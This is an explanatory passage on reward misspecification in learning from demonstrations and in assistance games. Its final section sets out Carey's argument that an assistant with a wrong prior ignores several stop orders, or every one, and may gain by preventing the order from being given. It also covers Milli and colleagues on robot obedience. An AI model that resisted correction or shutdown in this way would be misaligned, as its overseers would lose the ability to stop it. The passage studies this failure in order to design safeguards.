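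A broad distribution over rewards can also prevent useful action. In another test, both sources favoured cake, with weights of about 0.1 and 1. A Gaussian centred between them, with variance 1/2, gives about a 22% probability that the person dislikes cake. The robot using this Gaussian failed to make a cake, while robots using the other methods succeeded.

Neither MIRD nor MIRD-IF helps with an omission that both sources share. If Alice never mentioned lava and never encountered any, lava may have a weight of 0 in both sources, and therefore in every combination of them. The Gaussian would leave some uncertainty about lava, but for the same reason that it left doubt about cake.

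### A cost for behaviour the expert never shows

Experts sometimes omit a behaviour because they don't need it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* gives the example of two doors, one hiding gold (reward 10) and the other a tiger (reward −100). The learner can listen for the tiger, which has a reward of −1. The expert already knows where the tiger is and never listens. A learner that copies the expert's choices without knowing where the tiger is opens each door half the time, for an average return of −45 before discounting. Listening first would return 9 if the learner's hearing is perfect.

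The demonstrations contain no information about the reward for listening, so the programmer supplies a prior over it. The method infers the other rewards from the demonstrations and rescales them to a known range. It then gives listening a reward of $k\,r_{\max}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $k$ has a prior between −10 and 1 in this example. The learner plans by taking into account what it could discover by listening.

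The learner receives no rewards while acting, so it learns nothing about $k$, and only the mean of the prior on $k$ affects its plan. With perfect hearing, the mean need not be accurate, because listening once is better than guessing whenever $k$ is above −5.5. In experiments where listening was less reliable, a higher mean led the learner to listen longer and find the gold more often. At a mean of 1, it sometimes listened for the whole episode without opening a door. In a larger gridworld, a middle range of means led to about as much exploration as a reward written by hand.

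However, the programmer must know in advance which states are safe to explore. This is a reasonable requirement for listening at a door, but in unfamiliar terrain the programmer may not know which states are safe.

### Noticing that nothing fits

A learner can also check whether any reward in its support explains the demonstrations. In the lorry example, the posterior predicted 27 overtakes in 100 opportunities, but the driver made 88. The difference is about 14 standard deviations, so something in the model must be wrong.

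In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) build this check into the inference. Their robot estimates $\beta$, the reliability of the person's choices, along with the reward. If no reward in the support fits those choices, the best estimate of $\beta$ is low. In the lorry example, every allowed reward makes overtaking less likely than staying behind, so the best explanation is $\beta = 0$, which means random driving. All the rewards then fit equally well, and the posterior returns to the prior instead of concentrating on −1.

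A low $\beta$ can also mean that the person really is acting almost at random. The check misses rewards that are wrong but fit well. For example, the outside-lane explanation predicts the hurried driver's overtaking perfectly, so the error would not show until the motorway was empty.

Once a learner detects a problem, it can ask for information. In the earlier example, the three possible lava weights were 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and crossing saved 0.6. If the robot could learn the true weight first, it would cross in the first two cases and go around in the third. Its average gain would be (2.1 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.9, compared with 0.6 for always crossing and 0 for always going around. Asking is therefore worth up to 0.3 to a robot that plans with the average reward and up to 0.9 to one that plans for the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be key to dealing with flawed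 rewards. But the question has to be about lava, and a robot with a confident prior that lava is harmless would assign no value to asking it.

### An assistant that resists correction

A wrong prior is more serious if it leads a system to ignore the person trying to correct it. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. If the person orders the assistant to stop, the assistant can infer that its current action is probably harmful under that reward function, which gives it a reason to obey.

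Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that this reason can disappear if the programmer gets the prior or the form of the reward wrong. Suppose an action is worth either 1 or −10, and the prior gives the harmful value a probability of one in a thousand. The assistant believes that the person orders it to stop in 80% of harmful cases and, by mistake, in 20% of harmless ones. If the mistakes are independent, each order multiplies the odds of harm by 4. The assistant should stop once the odds exceed 1 to 10, so it ignores the first three orders and obeys the fourth. If the prior gives the harmful value zero probability, the assistant never obeys, because it treats every order as a mistake.

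One reply is that the prior should never rule anything out. Enough orders will then eventually succeed, but that may be too late if the first mistake does serious damage. Another reply is that perfect obedience also has drawbacks. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers their preferences correctly can do better than one that follows every order. The paper also studies how a robot could detect that its model of those preferences is wrong, and suggests that it should err on the side of obedience.

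Detecting that the model has failed helps only if the assistant responds appropriately. An assistant that lowers its estimate of $\beta$ when no reward function fits the person's behaviour will treat her as less reliable and may give even less weight to her next order. It would need a separate rule to stop or ask when its model fails.

Carey favours safeguards that rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module instead of the entire prior. An order to stop could then take effect whatever the assistant believes about the reward. He also notes that an assistant confident in the wrong reward may still expect to gain by preventing the order from being given, and that a simple module that only carries out orders would not remove that incentive.
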